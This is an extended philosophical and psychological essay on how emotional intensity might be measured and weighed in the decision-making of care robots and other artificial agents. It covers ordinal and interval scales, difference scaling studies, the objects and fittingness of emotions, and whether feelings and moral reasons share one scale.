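Johannes von Kries, a contemporary of Fechner, argued that it was "simply unfathomable" for one pain to be exactly ten times as strong as another. Many people share this intuition, but Fechner evidently did not. Larroulet Philippi points out that one person's inability to imagine something gives others no reason to stop trying.

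A stronger premise is that all degrees of a quantity must be of the same kind. The mathematician Jules Tannery gave the example of an object that heats up in the hand until the warmth becomes pain. Larroulet Philippi accepts that increments must be alike in some sense before anyone can compare them. But Tannery never explained how alike they must be, and he conceded that neighbouring sensations differ less than distant ones.

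Tannery also argued that warmth and pain differ in kind because they involve different nerves. Larroulet Philippi replies that one attribute can have many causal bases. For example, one animal may be fitter for survival because of its long legs and another because of its good sight. By the same reasoning, even if strong fear involves bodily processes that mild fear lacks, the intensity of fear could still be a quantity.

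The psychologist Joel Michell has since made the premise about sameness of kind more exact. He distinguishes degrees of an attribute from the differences between those degrees, using the example of a scale of how independently older people can live, which lists twelve abilities such as climbing stairs, bathing and dressing. A person who can do everything another can, plus one more thing, is more independent. But losing the ability to climb stairs differs in kind from losing the ability to bathe, so Michell concludes that neither loss is larger and that the two are not equal. On this view, degrees of independence can be ordered, but the differences between them are not quantities.

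One could similarly argue that moderate guilt differs from mild guilt by a wish to apologise, and severe guilt from moderate guilt by sleepless nights. It would then make no sense to ask which difference is bigger.

Larroulet Philippi's most damaging reply is that this description doesn't even give an order. If one person can climb stairs but not bathe, and another can bathe but not climb stairs, neither has all the other's abilities. Michell's account then implies that neither is more independent and that they are not equally independent. The same problem would arise for guilt if one person wanted to apologise but slept well, and another lay awake but had no wish to apologise. A designer who accepted the argument could not rely on ranking emotions instead, because some pairs would have no ranking.

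The other main reply is that researchers can distinguish an attribute from its signs, for example by treating guilt as an underlying state that causes both the apology and the sleeplessness. Differences between the signs would then not show that the state itself lacks distances between its degrees. Michell's contrast between a set of abilities and a uniform "stuff" also leaves out quantities such as force, which aren't stuff.

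Larroulet Philippi adds that postulating a quantity is not an answer by itself. When Charles Richter introduced earthquake magnitude in 1935, he tied it to the largest swing recorded by a particular type of seismometer, corrected for distance. This implied that stations in different places should assign the same magnitude to one earthquake, and that the ratio between the swings from two earthquakes should be the same at every distance. Either prediction could have turned out false. A researcher who treats guilt as a quantity needs similar tests, and Larroulet Philippi reports that critics find them rare in the human sciences.

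### Emotion as an order

Researchers in affective computing, which builds machines that recognise and respond to emotion, came to this question because they train machines on recordings labelled by people, who often disagree about the labels. In *The Ordinal Nature of Emotions*, Yannakakis, Cowie and Busso argue that people should rank emotional episodes against each other instead of giving each a number, and that emotion is ordinal by nature.

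Some of the evidence comes from FeelTrace, a program in which viewers continuously rate the emotion of someone in a recording. For recordings chosen to show one fairly steady emotion each, viewers' average ratings agreed almost perfectly, at 0.96 for valence and 0.98 for how activated the person seemed. Where the emotion changed, agreement was lower, at 0.53 and 0.69 on a different measure for which 0.7 usually counts as acceptable. Viewers could tell a happy recording from a sad one, but they disagreed about how far a person's mood had risen or fallen.

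Rankings did better in several comparisons. A version of FeelTrace in which viewers only marked increases and decreases produced more reliable labels. In another study, people rated their own tension while watching recordings of themselves playing a horror game. Changes in these ratings predicted their sweating during play better than the average ratings did. Systems trained to rank emotional speech performed more than 10% better than systems trained to predict categories or exact values.

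Yannakakis and colleagues connect these results to a psychological theory that people judge an experience by comparing it with others they remember, not by consulting an inner scale. Any number they give reflects where the experience falls among those others. If this is right, a patient who rates today's distress at 6 after a terrible week may be more distressed than one who gives the same rating after a calm week.

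These studies show that people report order more reliably than amounts, which could be a fact about reporting. Yannakakis and colleagues leave open whether the order lies in the emotion or in how people express it. Much of their evidence also concerns observers who labelled someone else's emotion. And their own figures for agreement among viewers make intensity look like an exception:

| Agreement about | Average level | Size of rises | Size of falls |
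|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Intensity | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

When viewers have to judge the size of a change, their agreement falls sharply for valence but hardly at all for intensity, which an emotion weight multiplies.

### How a scale can create a finding

The choice of scale can also affect what researchers conclude about the structure of emotion. Psychologists have long treated valence and arousal as independent because ratings of the two barely correlate. Kron, Goldstein and colleagues (*How Are You Feeling?*, 2013) suspected that the usual valence scale was responsible for the low correlation. That scale runs from unpleasant to pleasant with neutral in the middle, so someone with strong mixed feelings and someone with no feelings may both choose the midpoint. In a standard collection of pictures, an erotic scene and a mushroom received the same nearly neutral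 average valence rating.

Kron and colleagues showed 72 pictures to 30 students. Each student rated half of the pictures for valence on the usual scale, from −4 to 4, and for arousal, from 0 to 8. For the other half, they rated pleasant and unpleasant feelings separately, each from 0 to 8. Valence on the usual scale correlated with arousal at only −0.13, though the two had a weak U-shaped relationship. The sum of the pleasant and unpleasant ratings correlated with arousal at 0.75. This sum also predicted the skin's electrical activity, a sign of bodily arousal, about as well as the arousal ratings did (0.46 against 0.47).

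The students had not changed how they judged the pictures. When the researchers subtracted the unpleasant ratings from the pleasant ones, the result had a correlation of 0.96 with the usual valence scale. Valence and arousal seemed independent largely because the two ratings were subtracted, when they could have been added.

This shows that representing an emotion as a number can lose information before any weight is applied. Expected emotional reward, which subtracts distress from joy, has the same weakness. The evidence does not show that emotions are merely ordinal, and calculating the correlations involves treating the ratings as more than ranks.

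### Measuring the steps between feelings

The best evidence that emotional intensity is more than a rank order comes from the psychologists Martin Junge and Rainer Reisenzein. They accept that people are poor at assigning numbers to their feelings, so they give them the easier task of comparing them. The idea goes back to Joseph Plateau, who suggested in 1872 that people can tell which of two sensations is stronger and whether the difference is large or small, but cannot state the ratio between them.

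In their method, called difference scaling, a participant sees two disgusting pictures and reports which is more disgusting and by how much, from "just barely more" to "extremely more". Twelve pictures make 66 pairs. A statistical model assumes that each picture evokes a certain intensity, that the participant senses the difference with some random error, and that the answer depends on which range the sensed difference falls into. A program finds the intensities that best explain all 66 answers. The model treats the answers only as ordered categories and does not assume that the steps between them are equal.

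A program can fit numbers to almost any set of answers, so the researchers also have to check that the numbers form an interval scale. Measurement theory sets out the axioms for this. One is that people can order differences in intensity consistently. If the step from picture A to B is larger than the step from C to D, and the step from C to D is larger than the step from E to F, then the step from A to B must be larger than the step from E to F.

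The other main requirement is that steps in intensity add up. If four pictures, A, B, C and D, evoke increasing disgust, and the step from A to B is larger than the step from C to D, then the step from A to C must be larger than the step from B to D, because both include the step from B to C. With intensities of 10, 40, 50 and 60, for example, the first two steps are 30 and 10, and the combined steps are 40 and 20. Researchers call this rule the quadruple axiom. Someone would violate it by judging the step from A to B larger than the step from C to D, but the step from A to C smaller than the step from B to D.

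Junge and Reisenzein (2016), in *Metric scales for emotion measurement*, tested the axiom in three groups of students. One group judged pleasant and disgusting pictures, another judged surprising and amusing quiz items, and the third judged their relief and disappointment over lotteries in which they had avoided a possible loss or missed a possible win. Participants also rated each emotion directly, on scales from "not at all" to "extremely". For participants who passed the axiom test, the researchers checked whether the direct ratings matched the fitted intensities apart from random error.

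| Emotion | Students | Passed the axiom test | Correct answers among those who passed | Direct ratings also passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 37 | 97% | 68% | 44% |
| Disgust | 37 | 81% | 62% | 23% |
| Surprise | 34 | 88% | 65% | 20% |
| Amusement | 34 | 71% | 61% | 46% |
| Relief | 39 | 74% | 59% | 38% |
| Disappointment | 39 | 97% | 67% | 45% |

The last column gives a percentage of those who passed the axiom test. Most people's direct ratings did not form an interval scale, although on average they still correlated at about 0.82 with the fitted intensities. Comparison seemed to help here too. When participants arranged prints of the pictures along a metre-long ruler, 75% of those eligible passed for pleasantness and 57% for disgust, but they did this task last, so practice may have contributed.

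### How far the axiom test goes

Reisenzein and Junge (2024), in *Measuring the intensity of emotions*, conclude from these results that difference scaling produces an interval scale for most people. This conclusion is less secure than the pass rates suggest, because those who passed averaged only 59% to 68% correct answers, and guessing would give 50%. Older studies often required about 90%.

Junge and Reisenzein reasonably explain the low scores by noting that many of the differences were small, and people make mistakes about small differences even if their feelings have a perfect interval structure. So for each participant they simulated an ideal judge with the same intensities and the same amount of random error. These simulated judges averaged only 62% to 68%. A participant failed only if they did significantly worse than their simulated counterpart.

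But this makes the test lenient towards inconsistent people, because their answers raise the estimate of random error, which lowers the standard they have to meet. In the relief study, all 39 students passed the statistical test, although ten got fewer than half the cases right. The researchers reclassified those ten as failures. They argue that the hundreds of test cases in the first two studies gave the test a good chance of detecting moderate violations, but they did not study this systematically.

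The test also did not check the axiom that matters most to Michell, because participants never compared one difference with another. The researchers inferred these comparisons from participants' answers, counting "much more disgusting" as a larger step than "a little more disgusting". An order inferred this way is automatically consistent, so if two steps in disgust were incomparable, the response scale would have hidden it. *Measuring the intensity of emotions* replies that people do seem able to order such differences, and that studies of sensation usually confirm it. For instance, most people would agree that the step from mild to very strong pleasure is larger than the step from barely noticeable to mild pleasure.

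More persuasive evidence comes from using the numbers to test a theory, as Richter did. In an earlier experiment, Junge and Reisenzein varied the size and probability of lottery prizes and losses, and tested a formula that derives disappointment and relief from what a person believes and wants. The formula explained more than 90% of the variation in intensity for 68% of participants with one version of difference scaling and for 90% with another. With direct ratings, it did so for only 13% of participants when predicting relief and 38% when predicting disappointment. If the numbers recorded only an order, there would be no particular reason for them to fit a quantitative formula so closely. But the second version of difference scaling treated the answers as equally spaced, and part of the improvement came from lower random error.

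The evidence suggests that differences in the intensity of some emotions are meaningful, at least within one person, but it doesn't yet extend to guilt or shame. Difference scaling doesn't normally locate the zero point, so the researchers estimated it from direct ratings. They acknowledge that no fully satisfactory method makes one person's unit comparable with another's. A robot would need comparable units to weigh one patient's distress against another's. Difference scaling also requires people to experience or imagine the same events repeatedly, which is easier with pictures of mouldy bread than with a patient's fear of an operation.

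### Numbers that a designer defines

A designer could reply that Bergson's argument doesn't apply to machines, because a robot's fear is whatever the program defines it to be, whereas human fear existed before anyone tried to measure it. If EMA calculates fear as probability times importance, a fear of 0.8 is exactly twice a fear of 0.4. The same is true of the steering strength in a language model.

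This reply works as long as the variable's name makes no difference. Arkin's military robot loses the use of its weapons when a variable called "guilt" passes a threshold, and the rule would have the same effect under any other name. An inspector can judge the rule by the robot's conduct, without asking whether 57.75 is the right amount of guilt.

The reply is weaker when the number has to represent something outside the program. If a robot records a patient's distress as 0.6, the accuracy of that figure depends on how distressed the patient is. The robot would probably get the figure from a direct rating or an estimate of one, and most people's direct ratings failed the test for an interval scale. A hospital that uses such ratings in a weighted sum is assuming that equal gaps between numbers represent equal gaps between feelings, which they may not.

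Designers also tend to justify an emotional term by pointing to the role of emotion in human judgement. That justification limits how they can define the scale. If a designer programs sadness to rise in direct proportion to the probability of a loss, for instance, the robot's sadness at a 50% chance would be four times as strong as the Battleship study suggests, and the human evidence would no longer support the decisions that follow from that sadness.

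Even an artificial scale requires the designer to make and defend a choice. In the opening example, the robot calls the doctor under one definition of emotional intensity but not the other. Both definitions are consistent and preserve the order, so the designer can't appeal to measurement to choose between them. The choice is about how the robot should treat patients. The designer could make this choice openly by presenting ethicists, nurses and patients with many dilemmas and adjusting the scale until the robot's decisions match their considered judgements. The numbers would then measure how much influence those people think an emotion should have, rather than how intense it is. This would still leave open whether emotion and other reasons can share one scale.

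### Decisions that need only an order

If intensity were only ordinal, there would be no justification for averaging emotions, multiplying intensity by probability, or calculating expected emotional reward. Several other ways of using emotion would be unaffected.

The simplest way to use emotion without treating its intensity as a quantity is to let it break ties. If two plans are equally good on reasoning, the robot can choose the one that would bring less guilt, and rescaling the guilt values won't change the choice as long as their order stays the same. Rescaling also makes no difference when one plan is better on both reasoning and emotion. Shaheed and Cunningham's agents compare plans by the moral stage of the emotions they would bring, and don't use intensity at all.

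Thresholds also still work if the designer defines them by an example instead of a number. A robot could stop and ask for help whenever its expected guilt is at least as strong as it would be for missing a dose of heart medicine. Squaring every intensity would square the threshold as well and leave the decision unchanged. But unlike Arkin's robot, this one could not add up small pangs of guilt until they reached the threshold.

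If emotions are purely ordinal, an emotion weight could serve only as a limit on emotion's influence. Suppose the reasoning scores are 0.6 for calling the doctor and 0.4 against, as before, and emotional scores always lie between 0 and 1. However the designer rescales them, the gap between two emotional scores stays below 1, so reasoning always outweighs emotion if the emotion weight is one sixth or less. Above that, some rescaling lets emotion outweigh reasoning. But no weight short of 1 can guarantee that it does, because a rescaling can always shrink the emotional gap almost to nothing. A designer could therefore guarantee that compassion never overrides a sufficiently strong reason, but could not guarantee that strong compassion ever overrides one.

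A machine could also learn an order directly from people's judgements about which of two cases should make a robot feel guiltier, and then rank new cases in the same way. Yannakakis and colleagues point out that such systems can output an intensity for each case. However, many sets of numbers produce the same ranking. Squaring positive outputs, for example, leaves their order unchanged. A designer who put the outputs into a weighted sum would again be relying on the sizes of the gaps between them, which the comparisons didn't establish.

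## What an intensity number leaves out

Even if a robot could record the strength of an emotion as reliably as a scale records weight, a designer who read that the robot's emotion about a patient had an intensity of 0.8 would not know what the robot was inclined to do.

### Fear and compassion at equal strength

Take the patient who refuses heart medicine and begs the robot not to tell the doctor. Each of these emotions could have an intensity of 0.8:

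| Emotion | What it is about | How it presents its object | What it inclines the robot to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | The missed dose | As a danger | Call the doctor |
| Compassion | The patient's distress | As suffering | Keep quiet and stay |
| Anger | The daughter who hid the pills | As having done wrong | Confront the daughter |
| Shame | The robot's own late delivery | As a failure to meet its standards | Admit the mistake |

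The philosopher Anthony Kenny introduced terms for the two middle columns in 1963. The particular object of an emotion is what the emotion is about, and its formal object is the property a person ascribes to that thing by having the emotion. Massin (2021) explains in *The reactive theory of emotions* that Kenny defined formal objects for verbs in general. For example, one can dry only what is wet. Likewise, one can fear only what seems dangerous, even if it is harmless.

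The formal object also shows how to justify an emotion. Someone asked why they are angry can point to the other person's contemptuous tone, because being angry about something involves seeing it as a slight. Nobody can justify an intensity of 0.8 this way without first saying which emotion it measures.

Ronald de Sousa later distinguished two types of particular object. If the robot is angry with the daughter for hiding the pills, the daughter is the target and the fact that she hid them is the propositional object. Some emotions have only one of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who is angry about how their life has turned out but not angry with anyone. A program that required a target for every emotion would have to record one here that doesn't exist. Moods such as general gloom seem to have no object, which makes them the closest human counterpart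 to a bare intensity, though the philosopher Peter Goldie argued that even a mood is about the whole world.

Defenders of the emotion weight can fairly reply that the weighted sum uses an emotional score for each option, not a bare intensity. Fear raises the score for calling the doctor, while compassion raises the score for keeping quiet. The scores therefore already reflect the emotion's object and kind when the program applies the weight. This justifies a single weight as the last step of the calculation, but an appraisal model or a language model still has to do the harder step of turning an emotion into scores.

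A hospital that wanted its robots to be more compassionate but no more fearful would need a separate weight for each kind of emotion instead of a single intensity number. The same is true of steering a language model.

Different emotions can lead to the same act, so a robot needs to store more than what each emotion inclines it to do. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of someone who might limit contact with a dog out of fear if it is dangerous, disgust if it is slimy, or pity if it is fragile. A robot that stored only "avoid contact" would lack the information to decide when to stop, since muzzling the dog, for example, removes a reason for fear but not for disgust. Recording bodily agitation as a second number would probably not help much. Clore and Ortony (2013), in *Psychological Construction in the OCC Model of Emotion*, hold that the situations emotions signify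 distinguish one emotion from another better than bodily responses do.

The philosopher Daniel Shargel doubts that emotions have objects. In some experiments, participants seem to be mistaken about what their emotion is about. Shargel argues that the emotion has no true object for them to be mistaken about, and that any state of fear makes anything apparently dangerous seem more dangerous. If he is right, a number labelled "fear" with no object attached would describe human fear fairly well. It would still be a poor design for a robot, because fear about a missed dose would also make the robot hesitate on the stairs.

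### Judgements, perceptions and a glass floor

Many philosophers think that an emotion is itself an evaluation. Martha Nussbaum considers it a kind of judgement, so to be angry with someone is to judge that they have wronged you. Christine Tappolet considers it more like a perception. Someone who fears a tiger experiences it as dangerous, and can do so without having the concept of danger. On either view, the fear represents the tiger as dangerous, and a number for the fear's intensity leaves that out.

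The two views differ over emotions that persist against a person's better judgement. Visitors to a transparent platform over the Grand Canyon may judge it safe and still be afraid. If fear is a judgement, they are contradicting themselves, which seems too harsh. Nussbaum accepts that people can hold both judgements at once. She also counts a wordless acceptance of how things seem as a judgement, so animals and infants can have emotions too. Critics reply that this makes the word "judgement" so broad that the theory has very little content. Tappolet compares the fear to a visual illusion, such as a straight pencil that looks bent. Bennett Helm objects that fearing a platform one judges to be safe is somewhat irrational, because fear motivates one to act, whereas seeing a bent pencil is not irrational at all.

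A weighted sum lets such a fear influence the decision. Suppose a robot has to carry medicine across a walkway with a glass floor, and later has to decide whether to leave a patient who seems stable but has turned grey. The scores are invented:

| Option | Reasoned score | Emotional score (fear) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the walkway | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Take a long detour | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Leave the patient | 0.7 | 0.3 |
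| Call a nurse | 0.3 | 0.6 |

At a weight of 0.5, the robot takes the detour, which scores 0.55 against 0.45 for crossing, although its own reasoning has found the floor safe. It would cross at any weight below about 0.43. But if the grey patient really is deteriorating, the robot's fear for the patient is fitting, and that fear prevails only at weights above about 0.57. No single weight gets both decisions right, because the weight controls how much fear counts, and the fear of the walkway is unfounded.

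### Correcting an unfitting emotion

An emotion is fitting if it is correct about its object, and warranted if the available evidence supports it. It can be warranted without being fitting. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, fear of a shark swimming beside you is fitting, while fear of a realistic remote-controlled replica is unfitting but warranted. Similarly, a robot may hear a crash in a television drama and fear that a patient has fallen. Its designer should correct the fear of glass floors but leave the fear of crashes alone, since the next crash may be a patient falling.

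Fear can be out of proportion to its object, as terror at a paper cut is. If a robot overestimated every danger by the same factor, lowering the weight on fear would correct the error, but most errors are less uniform.

A defender of the single weight could add a second number for how fitting each emotion is, and multiply the emotional scores by it. If the fear of the walkway has a fittingness of 0, it no longer affects the decision and the robot crosses. This keeps the single weight, but the program now needs a way to judge fittingness. If it relies on the robot's reasoning, in which the grey patient is classed as stable, it will also exclude the fear about that patient, and emotion would then have no influence in exactly those cases where the reasoning is wrong.

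Michael Brady argues that emotions motivate people to look for information about whether those emotions are fitting. Someone who is afraid before giving a wedding toast may ask whether there is anything to fear, and whether a brilliant toast matters that much. This suggests a better use for the conflict between a robot's fear and its reasoning. The robot could respond by testing the floor or taking the patient's pulse. It would need a threshold for when to check, but no emotion weight.

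### Fitting emotions that are wrong to have

In 2000, Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson warned philosophers not to confuse whether an emotion is fitting with whether it is morally good to have. Amusement at a sexist joke may be fitting, because the joke is funny, and still be wrong. Someone who concludes that the joke isn't funny because one shouldn't laugh at it commits what they call the moralistic fallacy. According to a review of their later book, *Rational Sentimentalism*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, virtue is no guide to fittingness for the same reason. Virtuous people will not fear everything fearsome, for example. A designer who asked what an admirable nurse would feel would therefore learn little about which emotions are fitting. In a reply to D'Arms and Jacobson, the philosopher Yao argues that many familiar moral criticisms of emotion don't commit the fallacy.

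Combining the two assessments in one number loses information the robot needs to decide what to do next. Suppose a program multiplies an emotion's fittingness by how good it would be to act on it. One patient tells a very funny, cruel joke about another, so the robot's amusement scores 1 for fittingness and 0.2 for goodness. A third patient is probably faking pain, so the robot's compassion scores 0.2 for fittingness and 1 for goodness. Both products are 0.2. In the first case the robot has enough information and shouldn't laugh, but in the second it should find out whether the patient is in pain.

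The ethical standards in EEGS cover only whether it would be good to express an emotion towards a particular person, not whether the emotion is fitting.

Judging emotions by their results would not work either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a customer who has lost a receipt, shouts at a blameless clerk and gets the refund. The anger is unfitting even though it gets the customer the money. If a designer tuned a robot's emotion weights by how quickly it obtained supplies, the robot might well learn to get angry at pharmacists who had done nothing wrong.

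### What "more intense" means

Even the strength of an emotion has several parts. In *The complexity of intensity* (1992), Nico Frijda, Andrew Ortony, Joep Sonnemans and Gerald Clore used the term "overall felt intensity" for whatever goes into people's answers when they are asked how intense their reaction was. In *Variables Influencing the Intensity of Simulated Affective States* (1993), Elliott and Siegle adopted this as the quantity to calculate in the Affective Reasoner, a program that simulates agents with 24 types of emotion.

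Sonnemans and Frijda then investigated what else intensity might involve. For *The structure of subjective emotional intensity* (1994), they collected 222 instances of emotion. Participants answered a questionnaire about each one and drew a diagram of its course over time. The answers fell into six groups:

- how long the emotion lasted, and how long it took to begin and to peak
- bodily changes and a feeling of passivity
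- how much the person recalled and relived it
- how strong and drastic the impulse to act was, and how drastic the action
- changes in beliefs and in long-term behaviour
- overall felt intensity

Most of the specific dimensions correlated only moderately with overall felt intensity. A patient who feels mildly sad may therefore have a strong impulse to pull out a drip, and a nurse's brief guilt may affect the nurse's work for years.

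Duration is the clearest example. In *Intensity and Duration of Negative Emotions*, Brans and Verduyn (2014) asked 408 first-year students to recall recent episodes of six negative emotions, rate their intensity from 0 to 7 and say how long they lasted. The correlation between intensity and duration ranged from 0.27 for fear to 0.41 for guilt. Anger and fear had almost the same average intensity, at 4.66 and 4.65, but a typical episode of anger lasted about two and a half hours and one of fear just under an hour, after converting the average durations back from the logarithms used in the study. The students may have misremembered, but poor memory alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

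Some programs can't reproduce this pattern. In the shoplifting example from Silicon Coppélia, half of an emotion's intensity carries over to the next step. If nothing renewed it, any emotion at 0.8 would take three steps to fall to 0.1 and any emotion at 0.4 would take two, so intensity alone would determine duration. Giving each emotion its own rate of decay would not be enough. Brans and Verduyn found that people's appraisals of the event were the main predictor of intensity, while duration depended equally on those appraisals and on what people did about the emotion, such as brooding on it or distracting themselves.

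Whom a robot helps first can depend on whether it considers the peak or the duration of distress. Suppose one patient's distress reaches 0.9 for ten minutes and then drops to zero, while another's stays at 0.3 for an hour. The first patient has the higher peak, but their average over the hour is 0.15, half that of the second.

An intensity number also doesn't show how much effort someone is making to control the emotion. *The determinants of subjective emotional intensity*, for which 37 students reported one emotion a week for six weeks, describes intensity and control as affecting each other. A more intense emotion presumably requires more control, and successful control makes it less intense. A patient whose fear measures 0.4 may be mildly afraid, or may be working hard to contain a much stronger fear.

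Strong emotion may also change how an agent decides. Borotschnig (2025), in *Emotions in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that high intensity makes impulsive responses more automatic and harder for deliberation to override. A fixed weight can't reproduce this because it gives emotion the same share of the decision at every intensity, so the weight would have to increase with intensity.

The best defence of a single intensity number is that a decision needs only one of these dimensions, the strength of the impulse to act. This works for a single decision, but the designer then has to measure that impulse rather than overall felt intensity, which is what a patient reports when asked "How intense is your fear?" The number also leaves out guilt that matters mainly for its effect on later conduct.

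Elliott and Siegle keep one number for intensity but don't rely on it alone. An agent in their program may be especially angry because she already feels unwell, or because she was already annoyed with the person responsible. Both causes can produce the same intensity, so the program also passes the values that produced it to the part that chooses her action. She might then rest if she feels unwell, or complain if she was already annoyed with the person.

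### Mixed emotions

A patient who is about to go home can feel strong relief (0.7) and equally strong fear of being alone (0.7), which gives the same net valence of 0 as a patient who doesn't care either way. A robot should ask only the first patient what is worrying them.

Separate totals for positive and negative emotion solve this problem, but not the one in Elliott and Siegle's example of a woman who has lost her job. She is sad about losing her colleagues and her comfortable life, and afraid of running short of money. If she was already anxious, she is mostly afraid and wonders how to pay the rent, whereas if she was already depressed, she is less afraid and more sad. Her total negative emotion could be the same in both cases, but financial advice would help more in the first and company in the second.

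The designer therefore needs a number for each kind of emotion, and even that may not be enough. A patient can be afraid of an operation and also afraid that nobody is feeding the cat. The robot could not infer from one combined figure for fear that a phone call to a neighbour could remove half of it. It needs a list of emotions, each with its own object and intensity, which is roughly what EMA maintains. The robot could still reduce the list to a single total when choosing between plans, but it would have to keep the list to identify which plans to consider.

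The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in *The intensity of emotion* (1999) that emotions don't mix, because the emotional system produces only one at a time, though it can switch quickly. On this theory, the patient going home alternates between relief and fear. A net valence of 0 would then be an even worse description, because the patient's valence would be either 0.7 or −0.7 at any given moment.

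### Emotion without feeling

Critics also object that a machine's emotion leaves out the experience. Misselhorn (2024), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, accepts that some machines can be moral agents in a functional sense, because they recognise morally relevant features of a situation and respond appropriately. But such a machine captures only the aspects of emotion that can be modelled apart from how emotion feels. It feels neither compassion for others nor the nagging guilt that people feel after doing wrong. On this view, a robot that apologises for a missed dose appears morally concerned but does not feel sorry.

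Misselhorn places these machines between two characters from Kant's ethics, the shopkeeper who treats customers honestly because it is good for business and the person who acts from duty. The machine ranks above the shopkeeper because it processes moral considerations as such, but it lacks the dutiful person's consciousness and will. Misselhorn also thinks that its status as a moral agent depends on people. The last surviving human would still be a moral agent, but if humanity died out while a chatbot for people in mental crisis kept running, the chatbot would no longer be one, because nobody would be left to interpret what it displayed.

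Functionalists reply that emotion can perform its function without being felt. Borotschnig proposes a program that stores an emotional tag with each remembered event. When a new situation resembles an old one, the program retrieves the tag, combines it with signals from its current needs and uses the result to select an action. Borotschnig argues that such a simple program has no experience, and calls systems like it "affective zombies". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most emotion theorists agree that an emotion can occur without conscious feeling, although the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux and the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett still identify emotions with conscious experiences.

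Díaz and Blatter, in *Reasons to Respond to AI Emotional Expressions*, argue that people's reasons to respond to an emotional display depend on which features of emotion accompany it, such as a tendency to act in a certain way, and not on whether the display is genuine. A child's tantrum over sweets expresses real anger, but parents still shouldn't serve sweets for dinner. If a robot is programmed to frown and then attack whoever is nearest, people have every reason to back away, whether or not it is angry. By the same reasoning, a patient can ask whether an apologetic robot will now check deliveries earlier, and can find out by watching it.

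This reply works for reliability but not for everything people want from compassion. A dying person may want company from a being that is moved by their death, and a robot that felt nothing would not give them that, even if it held their hand at the right moments. This matters little when the robot is deciding whether to call a doctor, but a good deal when it takes the place of a friend.

Misselhorn's criticism is no reason to prefer a richer model to a single weight. More numbers can distinguish fear from compassion and relief from indifference, but no vector or label would turn a variable into a feeling. The criticism applies equally to a robot with a single emotion weight and to an agent that derives guilt from explicit values and keeps a full record of what the guilt is about.

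## Whether feelings and moral reasons fit on one scale

A robot that measured its emotions accurately and recorded what each was about would still need a rule for weighing them against its duties. If that rule is a weighted sum, enough compassion can make up for a broken promise, and enough benefit for cruelty. Many philosophers deny that moral considerations can be traded off in this way.

The answer depends partly on what the emotional number stands for. Expected emotional reward measures the agent's own future feelings, so it counts a thief's shame against stealing but has no separate entry for the owner's loss. A number for compassion usually reflects the patient's distress, which is itself a moral reason, so the robot may count that distress twice. Suppose the robot first weighs the moral reasons, giving telling the doctor 0.6 points for the benefit to the patient's health and subtracting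 0.5 for the distress this will cause. Telling the doctor is then ahead by 0.1. If the robot subtracts another 0.2 for compassion, it keeps quiet, although it has learned nothing new about the patient.

If the robot's reasoning underestimates distress, it could correct its estimate directly. Compassion may also correct for this error, as a defender could reply, but a fixed weight makes the same correction whether or not the estimate was too low.

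### The case for one scale

An agent has to choose, and its choices imply a rate of exchange between the things at stake, even if nobody has written one down. Suppose a robot on one ward wakes the doctor over a 1% risk of serious harm, while a robot on another ward lets the doctor sleep despite a 10% risk. If the doctor could prevent the harm in either case, swapping the two decisions would cut the total risk by 9 percentage points and wake the doctor just as often. A hospital that refuses to compare sleep with safety can easily end up with the worse arrangement.

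Inconsistent preferences can also defeat an agent's own purposes. A robot that would rather help Ann than Bob, Bob than Carl, and Carl than Ann could spend the night walking between their beds without helping any of them.

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, proved that an agent with sufficiently consistent preferences chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of a single number, its utility. Their theorem covers choices between gambles and has four conditions:

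- Completeness: the agent prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers B to a gamble that is nearly certain to bring C, and prefers a gamble that is nearly certain to bring A to B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of some third outcome.

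The theorem says nothing about why the agent has these preferences. Consider a robot that never overrides a patient's refusal and looks after health only within that limit. Four numbers reproduce all its choices between certain outcomes:

| | Patient recovers | Patient stays ill |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal respected | 3 | 2 |
| Refusal overridden | 1 | 0 |

Respect adds 2 points and recovery adds 1, but this does not mean that the robot values respect twice as much as health. It never weighs the two against each other, and the numbers 10, 9, 1 and 0 would describe its choices equally well.

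Gambles would reveal whether a robot's duty to respect a patient's refusal is absolute. If the patient will otherwise stay ill, the continuity condition requires the robot to accept some tiny risk of overriding the refusal in return for a near-certain recovery. A robot with an absolute duty would refuse the gamble however small the risk, so no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function fits it. Such a duty is hard to live by, however, since a nurse who would accept no risk of killing a pedestrian could not drive to work.

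A single utility does not have to be a sum either. In the case of the patient who begs the robot not to tell the doctor, a compromise that scored 0.45 on both reason and emotion could not win under a weighted sum, whatever the weight on emotion. If the robot judges each option by the lower of its two scores, telling the doctor gets 0.2, keeping quiet gets 0.3 and the compromise wins with 0.45. This rule also puts every option on one scale. A sum needs a further assumption, roughly that a gain in one consideration is worth the same whatever the level of the others.

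The theorem also assumes completeness, so it can't show that duties and feelings are comparable. People sometimes have to choose between options they can't rank, and choosing one does not mean they judged it better.

### Values that resist comparison

Suppose a care robot has half an hour and can either sit with a frightened patient or keep a promise to help another patient phone a sister. An experienced nurse might judge that neither option is better. If the two were exactly equal, a slight improvement to one would make it the better option. Yet if the robot could spend 35 minutes with the frightened patient instead of 30, the nurse would probably still think that neither was better.

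Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang both discuss cases with this structure but draw different conclusions. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz calls such options incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal, so there is no decisive reason to choose one over the other. Chang thinks they are comparable, but stand in a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". She also distinguishes comparison from measurement, since people can often tell which of two things is better without a unit for measuring either.

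John Broome offers a less radical explanation: "better" is vague in such cases, as "bald" is. A designer could allow for vagueness by giving each option a range of scores instead of a single score. If sitting with the patient scores between 0.50 and 0.70 and keeping the promise scores between 0.55 and 0.65, the ranges will still overlap after five more minutes are added. But the robot can't decide what to do from overlapping ranges alone, so Broome's explanation leaves it with the same practical problem as Raz's and Chang's.

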